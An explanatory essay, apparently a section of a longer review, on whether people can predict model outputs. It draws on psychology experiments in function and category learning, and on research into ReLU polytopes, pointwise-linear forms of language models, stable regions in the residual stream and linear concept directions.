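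If the model is known to be linear, all of these methods reveal its behavior exactly. For a small enough change, the slope at the input reliably predicts the model's response. A person who can run the model can also try different inputs. For example, they may want to know whether changing one input by up to 5% can move the output by 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, any such effect must extend over a range of nearby values, so random trials are likely to find it. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five trials have about a 92% chance of finding it. If ten inputs can change together, it takes roughly 20,000 trials to have a chance above 90%.

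Participants in Arora and colleagues' study could try inputs in this way, making an average of 7.5 edits per review and seeing the model's output for about 225 different texts. This helped them see what a particular edit would do, but their guesses about new reviews stayed close to chance.

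## How people learn straight lines, curves and category boundaries

People can also learn how a model behaves by watching its outputs, without a formula or explanation. Psychologists have studied this kind of learning since the 1960s, using invented quantities and simple shapes instead of machine-learning models. In function learning, people predict one quantity from another, such as a plant's height from its dose of a hormone. In category learning, they sort objects into groups. In most of these experiments, they guess the answer for each case and then see the correct one. If human minds favor linear structure, people should learn it from fewer examples in both kinds of task.

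### Learning a line or a curve

In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) asked 108 students to learn how an unknown substance affects arousal. A bar on the screen showed the amount of the substance, x, from 0 to 100. The students predicted the level of arousal by filling in a second bar, from 0 to 250, and then saw the correct level. A third of the students learned the straight line 2.2x + 30, a third learned an exponential curve that rises and then levels off, and a third learned the quadratic curve 210 − (x − 50)²/12, which rises until x is 50 and then falls.

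At first, the students were most accurate with the line and least accurate with the quadratic curve. By the end of the 200 training trials, which included feedback, all three groups were off by only about 2.4 units on average, so they had learned the curves as well as the line.

*A rational model of function learning* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2015) reviewed earlier experiments and found a fairly consistent order of difficulty. Rising straight lines are the easiest to learn, followed by falling ones. Curves are typically harder than lines, and harder still if they change direction. Cyclic functions, which go up and down repeatedly, are especially hard. In one of Byun's 1995 experiments, people's average error was 0.18 for a line, 0.28 for a quadratic curve and 0.68 for a cyclic function.

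Another of Byun's experiments compared a line with four curves. The S-shaped logistic curve was the hardest, with an average error of 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the line. Logistic regression uses this curve, and the JPMorgan Chase participants also found that model's outputs hard to predict.

This ranking may not always hold. Lucas and colleagues cite one possible exception to the advantage of lines, and people's errors also depend on how many examples they see, the order of those examples, and whether the accompanying story fits the data.

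### Predicting beyond the examples

During training, DeLosh and colleagues showed only amounts between 30 and 70. Afterwards, the students predicted the effect of new amounts without feedback. Between 30 and 70, their predictions were off by 3.2 units on average, only slightly more than at the end of training. Below 30 and above 70, most students continued in the right direction, but their predictions were too low for the line and too high for both curves.

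Students who learned the quadratic curve tended strongly toward straight lines when they extended it. The correct answer is close to 0 at either end of the scale, while a straight line continuing the curve's slope at 30 or 70 would reach roughly 80. The 29 students who extended the curve in both directions predicted 63 on average at the low end and 81 at the high end, much closer to the straight line than to the curve. Five others extended it only at the low end, and two just repeated levels they had seen in training.

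Even the students who learned the line don't seem to have worked out its formula, since someone who knew that the answer was 2.2x + 30 would be as accurate at 90 as at 60. The model that best fitted the students' predictions, which DeLosh and colleagues call EXAM, stores individual examples and draws a straight line through nearby ones to predict beyond them. Lucas and colleagues add that people tend to expect lines that rise and pass through 0, which would lower their predictions at the low end because the true line starts at 30.

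Lucas and colleagues also describe an experiment in which one person's answers became the next person's training examples. Each person's expectations change the answers a little, so after enough people the answers depend more on what people expect than on the original examples. In different runs, the original examples formed a rising line, a falling line, a U-shaped curve or random points. In all four cases, later answers tended toward a rising line through 0 with a slope of 1. People also tended to preserve falling lines, which suggests that they find these plausible too.

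One explanation is that linear relationships are common in everyday life. Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, had a language model write about 10,000 everyday prediction problems, such as predicting a person's weight from the calories they eat. About 75% of the relationships were linear, 12% exponential, 7% quadratic and 6% periodic, and most of the lines rose and started near 0. A neural network trained on these problems learned the same kinds of functions easily, or with difficulty, as people do. The percentages describe examples written by a language model, but the researchers found similar patterns in real datasets.

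People can continue to prefer lines despite much contrary evidence. In *Memory, perceptual, and motor costs affect the strength of categorical encoding*, participants learned to handle a family of objects whose properties followed a nonlinear pattern. They treated the pattern as linear even though this led to constant errors with some of the objects. The researchers had assumed that people would learn the nonlinear pattern.

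People can also learn more than one line. Lucas and colleagues cite a study of firefighters who learned two relationships between wind speed, the slope of the ground and the speed of a fire. They used one for fires labeled as ordinary forest fires and the other for fires labeled as "back burns", which firefighters set deliberately to limit later damage. In other experiments, people answered as if several lines overlapped, even when a single curve could fit everything they had seen.

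Most of this research involves a single input. It suggests that people who have watched a model's output rise with floor area will expect it to keep rising at the same rate, which is correct for a linear model. It doesn't show whether they could learn eight such rates at once and add up the results.

### Recognizing a curve but missing the number

People can learn a curve and still predict poorly beyond the examples they saw. Said and Fischer (2021), in *Extrapolation accuracy underestimates rule learning*, asked 511 people to predict the size of three shrinking bacteria cultures. One culture started at 1,430 and shrank faster and faster. Participants guessed its size at eight times, up to time 40, and saw the correct number after each guess. They then predicted its size at five later times without feedback. At time 65 the correct answer is about 190, while a straight line through the last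 two numbers they had seen gives about 650.

Across the three cultures, fewer than 20% of participants' sets of predictions were close enough to the correct curve to count as evidence that the participant had learned it. But when participants also had to choose the culture's graph from two straight lines, two exponential curves and two bell-shaped curves, more than half chose an exponential curve, compared with the third expected from guessing. Even among participants whose typed predictions for the culture that started at 1,430 had followed a straight line, 67% chose the right shape.

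In a second experiment with 660 people, some participants marked their predictions on a grid instead of typing numbers. Said and Fischer counted 50% of those who used the grid as having learned the curve for one culture and 57% for another, compared with 19% and 17% of those who typed. Part of this gap may come from the scoring, because Said and Fischer judged the drawings by shape and the typed predictions by distance from the correct numbers. When they required the drawn curve to get steeper at every step, the grid figures fell to 20% and 29%. Showing people all their earlier numbers on one screen didn't improve the typed predictions.

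Knowing that a model's output will fall faster and faster is useful for predicting it, even without knowing how far the output will fall. A test that scores only the number wouldn't measure this knowledge. It might also favor linear models, since people who assume a straight line when the calculation gets difficult will still be right about linear models.

### Sorting six shapes

When the output is a category, the closest equivalent to a straight line is linear separability, which means that one flat boundary can divide the categories without error. Some theories hold that people sort objects much as a linear classifier does. According to prototype theory, for example, people compare an object with the average member of each category, so linearly separable categories should be easier to learn. Exemplar theories hold instead that people compare an object with individual members they remember,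 so separability needn't matter.

Medin and Schwanenflugel (1981), in *Linear separability in classification learning*, ran four experiments to decide between these predictions and found no evidence that separability was a major constraint on learning. The evidence was weaker than its later influence suggests. The fourth experiment had only 16 people in each group, and just 11 of the 32 learned the categories well enough to meet the target. Levering, Conaway and Kurtz (2020), in *Revisiting the linear separability constraint*, therefore repeated that experiment's design with 270 students, more training, and simple shapes instead of photographs of faces.

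The shapes were squares or triangles, large or small, and black or white. Each student learned to sort six of the eight possible shapes into two categories, Alpha and Beta. The table shows one version of the task (the roles of the features varied between students).

| Category | Linearly separable | Not linearly separable |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha | small black triangle, large white triangle, small white square | small black triangle, large black triangle, small white square |
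| Beta | large white square, small black square, large black triangle | large white square, small black square, large white triangle |

In the separable version, every Alpha shape has two of the three features "triangle", "small" and "white", and every Beta shape has only one. The other version swaps the categories of the two large triangles. No set of weights can then sort the shapes, because a weight for "black" shifts every shape toward the same category, but painting the small white square black moves it from Alpha to Beta and painting the large white triangle black moves it from Beta to Alpha.

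The design also controls for similarity. In both versions, two different shapes from the same category share one feature on average, and two shapes from different categories share 1.33, so any difference in difficulty can't come from these averages.

Students found the non-separable categories easier. During training, they sorted 80.6% of these shapes correctly, compared with 74.5% for the separable categories. In a test without feedback, the figures were 92.3% and 83.8%. Levering and colleagues calculated that the 1981 experiment, with its small groups, would have had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting a difference of this size.

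The test also included the two shapes that students hadn't seen. In the separable version above, the small white triangle has all three Alpha features and the large black square has none. Students put these shapes in the expected categories only 53.7% of the time, which is no better than chance, even though they would be the easiest shapes for anyone who had learned to count features. Students who had made no mistakes on the six familiar shapes also did no better than chance, so learning a linear classifier's answers for those shapes hadn't enabled them to predict its answers for new ones.

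Some students probably memorized the shapes, since there were only six. Levering and colleagues argue that memorizing alone can't explain the results, because students would then have found both versions equally hard. The experiment also tested only whether people discover the rule for themselves. Anyone who was told that Alpha shapes have at least two of the three features could sort the small white triangle immediately.

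### The length of the rule

The length of a category's rule might determine how hard it is to learn, if separability doesn't. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) measures this length, or complexity, by writing each category as a logical formula with "and", "or" and "not", shortening the formula as far as possible, and counting how many times features appear in it. Suppose objects are either large or small and either red or green. The rule "large and red, or large and green" shortens to "large", so its complexity is 1. "Large and red, or small and green" can't be shortened, so its complexity is 4.

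Feldman tested 41 kinds of category with three or four features. Participants saw pictures of imaginary amoebas, sorted into examples and non-examples of a species, and then sorted them from memory. They made more mistakes when the rule was longer, and fewer when the smaller group was the one labeled as examples. Together, these two factors explained about half of the variation in accuracy. *Categorization Under Complexity* (Fass and Feldman, 2002) found that a related measure of description length also predicted performance well on categories defined by two dimensions, including very irregular ones.

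The non-separable shapes may have been easier because their rule is shorter. Rosedahl and Ashby (2022), in *Linear Separability, Irrelevant Variability, and Categorization Difficulty*, point out that the non-separable categories have a complexity of 5 and the separable ones 8. In the version above, the non-separable Alpha shapes are the black triangles and the small white square. The rule for them, "black and triangle, or small and white and square", uses five features.

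These counts assume that both unseen shapes are outside the Alpha category. But students only had to sort the six shapes they saw, and shorter rules can do that. "Black and triangle, or small and white" is enough for the non-separable version and mentions four features. "Triangle and either small or white, or else small and white" is enough for the separable version and mentions five. The non-separable rule is still shorter, but a difference of one is a less convincing explanation than a difference of three.

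Older evidence comes from six sorting problems that Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins introduced in 1961, described in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli* (Nosofsky and Palmeri, 1996). Each problem divides eight shapes into two groups of four. In one problem, black squares and white triangles go in one group, and white squares and black triangles go in the other. No flat boundary can separate these groups, but people can ignore size, and the rule has a complexity of 4. In another problem, a slanted plane can separate the groups, but people need all three features (color, shape and size), and the rule has a complexity of 6. People learn the first of these problems faster.

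Nosofsky and Palmeri then replaced the shapes with eight colors that differed in hue, brightness and saturation. Among their 288 students, those with the separable problem now made fewer errors. People can easily ignore a triangle's size but find it much harder to ignore a color's brightness and attend only to its hue. Kurtz (2005), in *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*, also found that the non-separable problem lost its advantage when the objects were harder to break down into features.

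Separability therefore helped when people had trouble telling the features apart. This result is little help for reading a linear model, because a person needs to know each input's value before applying its weight.

### Slanted boundaries

Logical rules work well for features with two values, but many inputs vary continuously. Rosedahl and Ashby tested such features with striped disks that differed in stripe width and angle. On a plot of width against angle, each category forms a long, narrow cluster. One group of students learned two clusters separated by a slanted straight boundary, and another learned two separated by a curved boundary. The researchers kept the gap between clusters the same and matched the conditions as closely as possible on a measure that compares the disks' similarity to others in their own category with their similarity to disks in the other category.

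Each of the three groups had 40 students. After 500 practice trials, the first two groups were almost equally accurate on the final 100, so the straight boundary gave no advantage. The third group also had the straight boundary, but its clusters were longer, stretched parallel to the boundary. The best way to sort the disks was the same, but the error rate was 32%, compared with 23% for the shorter clusters. The similarity measure had predicted this increase, because disks in a longer cluster resemble one another less.

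In a second experiment, Rosedahl and Ashby rotated the clusters so that the straight boundary depended on only one feature. Students then sorted 94% of the disks correctly, whether the clusters were short or long, compared with 77% for short clusters and 68% for long ones when the boundary was slanted. The boundary was straight in both experiments, and the gap between the categories was the same size.

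An upright boundary is easy to put into words, for example "narrow stripes are A and wide stripes are B". A slanted boundary is harder to describe because it combines width and angle, as in "A if the stripes are narrow for how steep they are". To apply that rule, people would have to decide how many degrees of angle make up for a given change in width, and everyday language has no common unit for the two. The problem can disappear when both features use the same unit. For example, "taller than it is wide" describes a slanted boundary between rectangles and is easy to apply.

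A linear classifier usually has a slanted boundary, because more than one input has a nonzero weight. A shallow decision tree tests one input at a time, so each of its boundaries is vertical or horizontal. This may partly explain why people in the worksheet experiment did better with trees, although they had the models in front of them and didn't have to learn from examples.

### When separable categories are easier

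Some experiments have found that people learn separable categories more easily. *Straight talk about linear separability (1997)* criticizes earlier research for using small categories that were hard to tell apart, and finds signs that separability matters more when categories are larger and more distinct. Rosedahl and Ashby also cite an experiment with four categories of dot patterns, in which each pattern was a random distortion of an original and the separable categories were easier to learn. They suggest that people may learn such patterns differently, by becoming familiar with the original.

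Some reported advantages are weak evidence. In *Multitask learning over shared subspaces*, people averaged 73.5% correct on linear tasks and 58.9% on nonlinear ones, but they always did the linear tasks second, after they had practiced. In a study with continuous features, Maddox and Filoteo (2001) found that non-separable categories were harder. According to Rosedahl and Ashby, that study had other purposes, and even a perfect sorter would have scored differently on its two kinds of category.

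In a 1986 experiment by Wattenmaker and colleagues, which Rosedahl and Ashby describe, participants read about four things a person had done and assigned the person to one of two categories. Separable categories were easier to learn when all four actions concerned the same trait, such as honesty, but non-separable categories were easier when each action reflected a different trait. People may find it natural to count honest acts, but they have no obvious reason to add an honest act to an adventurous one. A linear model might similarly be easier to learn if all its inputs were signs of the same thing, such as a borrower's reliability.

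### Predicting a score or a decision

Suppose someone is learning the original lending rule from the earlier example, which approves anyone with at least 6 points. A guarantor always adds one point, so a person who sees the scores and expects steady effects will soon notice this and can apply it to new applicants. If they see only the decisions, the effect of a guarantor is no longer steady, even though the model is the same. Adding a guarantor gets an applicant who has just a job (5 points) approved, but changes nothing for one who has only savings (3 points).

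People's preference for straight lines in function learning helps them predict the score, but it would mislead them if the score were curved. For instance, if each extra thousand in savings counted for less than the one before, they would expect the early gains to continue. The category experiments give little reason to expect that linearity generally makes the decision easier to predict. A person learning from approvals and refusals would probably do better with a rule like "approve anyone with a job", which is also linear but depends on only one input.

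## ReLU networks as collections of linear pieces

In the earlier experiments, people predicted neural networks either by working through every unit or by using a simpler surrogate. A ReLU network follows an exact linear formula on each of many polytopes, so someone who can predict a linear model might also be able to predict the network one piece at a time.

### From on and off to linear formulas

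A ReLU unit is "on" when the weighted sum of its inputs, plus a constant, is positive, and "off" when it isn't. For example, the function

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 × ReLU(x − 1)

is a small network with one input and two units. The first unit is on when x is above 0 and the second when x is above 1, which leaves three cases:

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Formula | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | off | off | 0 | 0 |
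| From 0 to 1 | on | off | x | 1 |
| Above 1 | on | on | x − 2(x − 1) = 2 − x | −1 |

A fourth combination, with only the second unit on, would need an x that is both below 0 and above 1.

The same reasoning works for a network of any size. Once we know which units are on, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 (on) or 0 (off). Only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers are then left. With one hidden layer, the output is

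W₂D(W₁x + b₁) + b₂ = (W₂DW₁)x + (W₂Db₁ + b₂)

Here W₁ and b₁ are the weights and constants of the hidden units, W₂ and b₂ are those of the output, and D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off. The right-hand side is a linear formula with weights W₂DW₁. For f with both units on, the weight is 1 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = −1 and the constant is (−2) × (−1) = 2, which gives 2 − x again. The same argument applies to networks with more layers, because applying one linear formula to the result of another gives a linear formula.

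*Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) explains why each on/off pattern defines a polytope. A unit in the first layer is on where w·x + b > 0 and off elsewhere, so its state depends on which side of a flat boundary the input lies. While the earlier units keep their states, the inputs to a later unit are linear in x, so its state gives another linear inequality in x. The inputs that satisfy the inequalities from all the units form a polytope.

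The slope of f drops from 1 to −1, so f isn't convex. This means the bounds from tangents and chords don't apply to every ReLU network.

A second layer can bend the boundaries. The extra unit in g(x) = ReLU(f(x) − 0.5) is on where f is above 0.5, which is between x = 0.5 and x = 1.5. Because f rises and then falls, this one unit adds two boundaries, and the three units together cut the line into five intervals. The first two intervals share a formula because g is 0 on both.

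Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call all five intervals activation regions, but count the two with the same formula as a single linear region. A merged region may not be convex. For example, if a network outputs the smaller of x₁ and x₂ when both are positive and 0 otherwise, the inputs it maps to 0 form an L shape. In a typical network, most neighboring polytopes have different formulas, so the numbers of activation regions and linear regions are close, and many researchers don't distinguish them.

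### Counting the pieces

A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of n units has at most

C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)

regions, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k units out of n. For f, this gives 1 + 2 = 3. Three units with two inputs draw three lines across a plane, which cut it into at most 1 + 3 + 3 = 7 regions, so one of the eight on/off patterns never occurs. With 20 units and 10 inputs, the limit is 616,666 regions, more than half of the 1,048,576 patterns.

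A network with a single hidden layer normally reaches this maximum, since random weights attain it exactly. In deep networks, the maximum can be much larger than the usual number of pieces. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) describes a deep network with only 3n + 4 units whose graph is a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth, so 34 units are enough for 1,024 teeth. But adding a little random noise to the weights and constants removes most of this structure.

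In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick proved an upper limit on the average number of regions in a given volume of input space for networks with random weights. This limit doesn't depend on the number of layers. Their calculations suggest that a network with N units and d inputs, where N is much larger than d, typically has about Nᵈ/d! regions in total, whether it is deep or shallow.

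They then tried to increase the number of regions by training networks to memorize random labels for points in a plane, a task that should favor many regions. Each network had three layers of 32 units, so the expected number was 96²/2 = 4,608. Each layer can cut an existing region into at most 529 pieces, so the total cannexceed 529³, or about 148 million. None of the trained networks had more than a small multiple of 4,608. Networks trained on handwritten digits also kept roughly the number of regions they started with, measured on flat slices through the input space.

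A unit in a later layer adds a boundary wherever its total crosses 0, so a unit whose total is f(x) − 0.5 adds two. To add many boundaries, the total must cross 0 many times, which requires steep or carefully coordinated slopes. Hanin and Rolnick argue that training is unlikely to produce such slopes.

Even so, networks usually have far too many regions for anyone to read all the formulas. A network with 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 100 units typically has about 19 trillion regions, and reading their formulas at one per second would take over 600,000 years.

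Having the list of formulas also wouldn't make forward simulation of a single new input much easier. To find the right formula, a person has to know which units are on, which usually means calculating their totals. With 10 inputs and one hidden layer of 20 units, this takes 200 multiplications. Finishing the network's own calculation then takes at most 20 more.

The number of pieces is still a poor measure of how hard a function is to predict. The function |x₁| + |x₂| + … + |x₂₀| has 1,048,576 linear regions, one for each combination of signs, but dropping the minus signs and adding gives the right answer in all of them. The formulas of a trained network also come from a shared set of weights, but there may be millions of weights and no short rule that summarizes them.

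### Predicting from one local formula

The formula that holds at the current input is enough to predict the effect of a small change. At x = 0.7, the function f has an output of 0.7 and a slope of 1, so raising x by 0.2 raises the output to 0.9. By the same formula, raising x by 0.8 would raise the output to 1.5, but the output falls to 0.5 because the second unit turns on at x = 1. The local formula is exact up to that boundary, but beyond it even the predicted direction of the change can be wrong.

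A computer can find the distance to the nearest boundary by dividing the absolute value of each unit's total by the steepest slope of that total at the input, then taking the smallest result. For f at 0.7, the results are 0.7 and 0.3, so the formula holds for any change smaller than 0.3. A fitted surrogate such as LIME's has no range in which it is guaranteed to match the model exactly.

In trained networks, the distance from an input to the nearest boundary between linear pieces is usually very small. Hanin and Rolnick measured it in networks that classify handwritten digits and found an average between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N, where N is the number of units. For 192 units, this is between 0.002 and 0.008. Changing a single pixel from black (0) to white (1) moves the input by 1, more than a hundred times as far.

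The formula may hold farther in a particular direction, since the measured distance is to the nearest boundary in any direction. Crossing one boundary also switches only one unit, so the new formula is often similar to the old one. But the differences can add up, as they did between images and their adversarial versions in Sotoudeh and Thakur's tests.

Describing exactly where a local formula holds can take many more numbers than the formula itself. *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks* (Gaines and Bi, 2026) proved that the polytopes of a network with d inputs have at most 2d faces on average, however many units or layers the network has. The average approaches this limit as networks grow. With 10 inputs, a polytope with 20 faces takes 220 numbers to describe, because each face needs 10 weights and a constant, while the local formula takes only 11. For an image of 28 by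 28 pixels, the limit is 1,568 faces, or about 1.2 million numbers. In the paper's experiments, polytopes that contained real data tended to have more faces than the others.

Woods and colleagues use polytopes to explain a network's outputs. Suppose a classifier outputs "yes" whenever f is above 0.5, and we want to explain its "yes" at x = 0.7. Their method lists the inequalities that define the polytope containing this point, x > 0 and x ≤ 1. It adds the condition for a "yes" on this polytope, x > 0.5, and removes any inequality implied by the others, in this case x > 0. The explanation is 0.5 < x ≤ 1.

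This explanation is always correct for the inputs it covers, but it doesn't cover every input that gets the same answer. The classifier outputs "yes" up to x = 1.5, so a person who thought the explanation was the whole rule would wrongly predict "no" at 1.2. To explain why the network didn't give another answer, the method moves from one polytope to the next, switching one unit at a time, until it finds a polytope containing an input that gets the other answer. It doesn't list all the polytopes, since even the best known method for doing that takes time proportional to their number.

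Woods and colleagues describe a network as "highly interpretable within the bounds of each polytope". This may be true with two or three familiar inputs. But in the apartment experiments, seeing all the weights of an eight-input linear model didn't help people predict its output. An exact formula with 784 weights would probably be no use to someone reading it unaided.

Woods and colleagues also say that researchers need to check explanations with real users, but they describe no such check of their own. Neither Hanin and Rolnick nor Gaines and Bi tested people. A useful experiment would give one group the local formula and another the formula plus the distance to the nearest boundary. Without the distance, people would probably rely on the formula too far from the input, just as they extend straight lines too far when they learn curves from examples.

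### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) proposed using polytopes to interpret networks. Single units are hard to interpret because many respond to unrelated things. One unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Many researchers interpret directions in activation space instead, but Black and colleagues pointed out that moving further along the same direction can switch later units on or off. When they scaled up one layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, the network classified the picture as a cheetah.

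Black and colleagues labeled each polytope with a code of 1s and 0s showing which units are on. Polytopes whose codes differ in only a few places usually have similar formulas, so they expected groups of nearby polytopes to have a single meaning. To test this, they clustered activations from InceptionV1 and the language model GPT-2. Most clusters had one recognizable subject, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the codes alone also produced meaningful groups, even though the codes leave out the sizes of the activations.

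These clusters are weak evidence for polytopes in particular. As Black and colleagues note, networks are approximately smooth functions, so very similar activations have similar effects. Many other accounts of meaning in networks also predict meaningful clusters. They also extracted 64 directions from a layer of GPT-2, and most of these seemed to have a single meaning across many polytopes.

They also expected more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the units that differed between the two codes and divided by the distance between the activations. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower for pairs from the same class. The difference was small but far too consistent to be due to chance, and it grew toward the later layers. An untrained version of the network showed no such difference.

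A third test had mixed results. If boundaries mark where a direction's meaning changes, the network's answer should change where boundaries are dense. When Black and colleagues shrank an activation vector, they found a dense band about halfway to zero. But when they enlarged the vector, the answer often changed where boundaries were sparse.

Readers of the work objected that every ReLU network has polytopes, including one with random weights, so their existence doesn't show that they mean anything. The density experiment partly addresses this objection, because the untrained network had polytopes but no difference in density between classes. Training therefore seems to affect where the boundaries go. But people can't infer from a small difference in average density what a particular polytope means or what the network will output there.

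In their replies, the authors said that directions and polytopes can both be meaningful, and that polytopes matter only for what a purely linear account can't explain. They also accepted that language models might rely more on directions. Many of these models rescale a vector each time a layer takes it as input, which could push the vector into a different polytope. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 3) is off at (3, 1) but on at (6, 2), the same vector doubled. Without the constant, the unit would be on for both. If every boundary passes through zero, rescaling never moves a vector into another polytope.

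Another reader asked how polytopes could help break a representation into parts. If "sunny day" is a direction, we can add it to the representation of a duck to represent a duck on a sunny day, but polytopes have no obvious equivalent. The authors agreed that this was a major open question.

Black and colleagues point out that when several features are active at once, it is hard to tell which units will be on without doing the calculation. This is a problem for prediction, because researchers would like to "mentally model a network's behavior without actually running it". They are not sure whether the extra detail of polytopes is worth the added complexity.

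Their approach builds on an account by Randall Balestriero and Richard Baraniuk, which describes networks as chains of max-affine splines. A max-affine spline is the largest of several linear formulas, like the convex function with 100 formulas in the earlier example. Each ReLU unit outputs the larger of two formulas, 0 and its own total. For ReLU networks, this account gives the same pieces as the polytope description, so it doesn't make the output any easier for a person to calculate. Balestriero and Baraniuk also extended it to units with smooth curves, which many language models have. With these units, the boundaries between pieces become blurred.

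### Exact linear forms of language models

Golden (2025) showed in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* that even a language model with smooth units has an exact linear form for any one prompt. One such unit, Swish, multiplies its input by the value of an S-shaped curve at that input. At x = 2, the curve's value is 0.881, so the output is 0.881 × 2 = 1.76. If we hold that value fixed, the linear formula 0.881x gives exactly the right output at x = 2.

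Golden froze the nonlinear factors in the whole model in this way, including those that determine how much each token (a word or part of a word) draws on the others. The model's output vector, from which it picks the next token, then becomes

y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

where each x is the vector for one token of the prompt and each J is a matrix. For versions of Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, the largest with 14 billion parameters, this reproduced the output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³.

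The method comes from ReLU networks without constants. Arcadia Science (2025) explains that multiplying the slopes by the input gives the exact output of such a network. For example, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has slopes of 1 and −1 at (3, 1), which give 3 − 1 = 2. The same slopes give the exact output throughout the polytope. With Swish, the frozen formula becomes inaccurate as soon as the input changes. Freezing Swish at x = 2 gives the formula 0.881x, which yields 2.64 instead of 2.86 at x = 3 and −1.76 instead of −0.24 at x = −2.

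Golden therefore calls the models "pointwise linear" rather than piecewise linear, and says that the matrices are very different even a short distance away. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), which could suggest that the formula holds nearby. The formula also gives the wrong slope at the point itself. At x = 2, Swish has a slope of about 1.09, but the formula gives 0.881.

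Matching a model exactly at one input with a linear function is not enough to predict its output at other inputs. For example, 3x equals x² at x = 3, but at x = 4, 3x is 12 and x² is 16. To find Golden's matrices, a computer has to run the model on the prompt, which already gives the output, and changing a word means calculating new matrices. The matrices are also far too large for a person to read. In the smallest Llama model that Golden analyzed, the matrix for each token has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries.

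The structure of these matrices may be more useful than their exactness. A few pairs of input and output directions usually account for nearly all of a matrix's effect. Golden found the words nearest to these directions. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", Qwen 3 14B predicts "only". In its later layers, the leading directions correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit", and "only" becomes prominent closer to the output.

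Golden also tested whether a matrix from one prompt could influence the answer to another. Adding the effect of a matrix from the prompt "The Golden Gate" made Qwen 3 8B continue "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge. Similar changes worked in Llama and Gemma models. These were pilot examples, but they show that adding a matrix's effect can steer an output toward a chosen subject. Golden didn't test whether people could predict the outputs from the matrices or the word lists.

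### Regions where the output hardly changes

Many changes inside a language model have little effect on its output, and people can predict that effect without a formula. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) looked for such changes in Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They recorded the last token's activation vector after the first layer for each of two prompts. They then went from one vector to the other in 50 steps along a straight line, put each intermediate vector back into the model, and measured how far the final activations moved.

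One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence with "in" instead of "very". The most likely next words were "quiet" and "a", respectively. For this pair and two other dissimilar pairs, the output of the smallest Qwen2 model barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. For similar prompts, such as two ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a roughly steady rate. The researchers take this to mean that both prompts were in the same region.

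When the measurement was repeated on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from books, the jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper with training. The change was almost linear in models with random weights, so training seems to create the stable regions. These regions are better candidates for meaningful units than single polytopes, because polytopes also exist in untrained ReLU networks.

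Stable regions also seem to be much larger than polytopes. Between two prompts, hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer of the smallest Qwen2 model changed sign, but the output usually jumped only once. Most of these sign changes would therefore matter little to someone predicting the output, and a count of polytopes would greatly exaggerate how many different behaviors they had to learn. Janiak and colleagues call this evidence about size indirect because they didn't measure the regions themselves. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

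The regions may follow meaning less closely than the examples suggest. In a larger sample, pairs of prompts whose outputs changed smoothly consistently ended in the same token, even when they had little else in common, such as "And when the" and "how much I am in the", while pairs with sharp jumps ended in different tokens. The researchers changed only the last token's activation, and did so after the first layer, so the regions may partly reflect which token came last.

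Someone who knew that a change would stay inside a stable region could predict that the output would stay about the same, which is simpler than applying a linear formula. But they would first have to work out where the region ends from the text of a prompt, rather than from an activation vector with hundreds or thousands of numbers. Janiak and colleagues didn't test whether people can do this. One test, based on their results, would be to show people pairs of prompts that differ in one word and ask whether the model's next word will change.

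## Linear directions inside language models

The stable-region experiments moved a language model's activations along straight lines from one prompt to another. Many researchers look instead for directions in activation space that have a meaning, such as one that leads from English to French or from gloom to joy. According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent high-level concepts as such directions. If this is right, researchers who know a model's directions might be able to predict how its output will change when they push its activations along one of them.

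### Three claims about concepts

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) calls the idea "not one hypothesis but a family". Three claims matter for prediction:

1. A linear formula applied to the activations, known as a linear probe, can tell whether a concept is present.
2. Adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the activations changes one concept in the output and leaves unrelated concepts alone. Researchers call this steering.
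3. Concepts combine by addition, so the vector that leads from "man" to "woman" also leads from "king" toward "queen".

Park and colleagues made these claims exact for the last step of a language model. By then the model has turned the text into a vector λ. It also has a vector γ for each word, and it gives each word a probability proportional to e^(λ·γ). For any two words, this means that

log(P(queen) / P(king)) = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

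The log-odds are therefore a linear function of λ. Adding c times a vector v to λ adds c × v · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) to the log-odds, whatever the text was. If v is also at right angles to γ(King) − γ(king), the odds of a capital letter don't change. The third claim requires γ(queen) − γ(king) to point the same way as γ(woman) − γ(man), though their lengths may differ.

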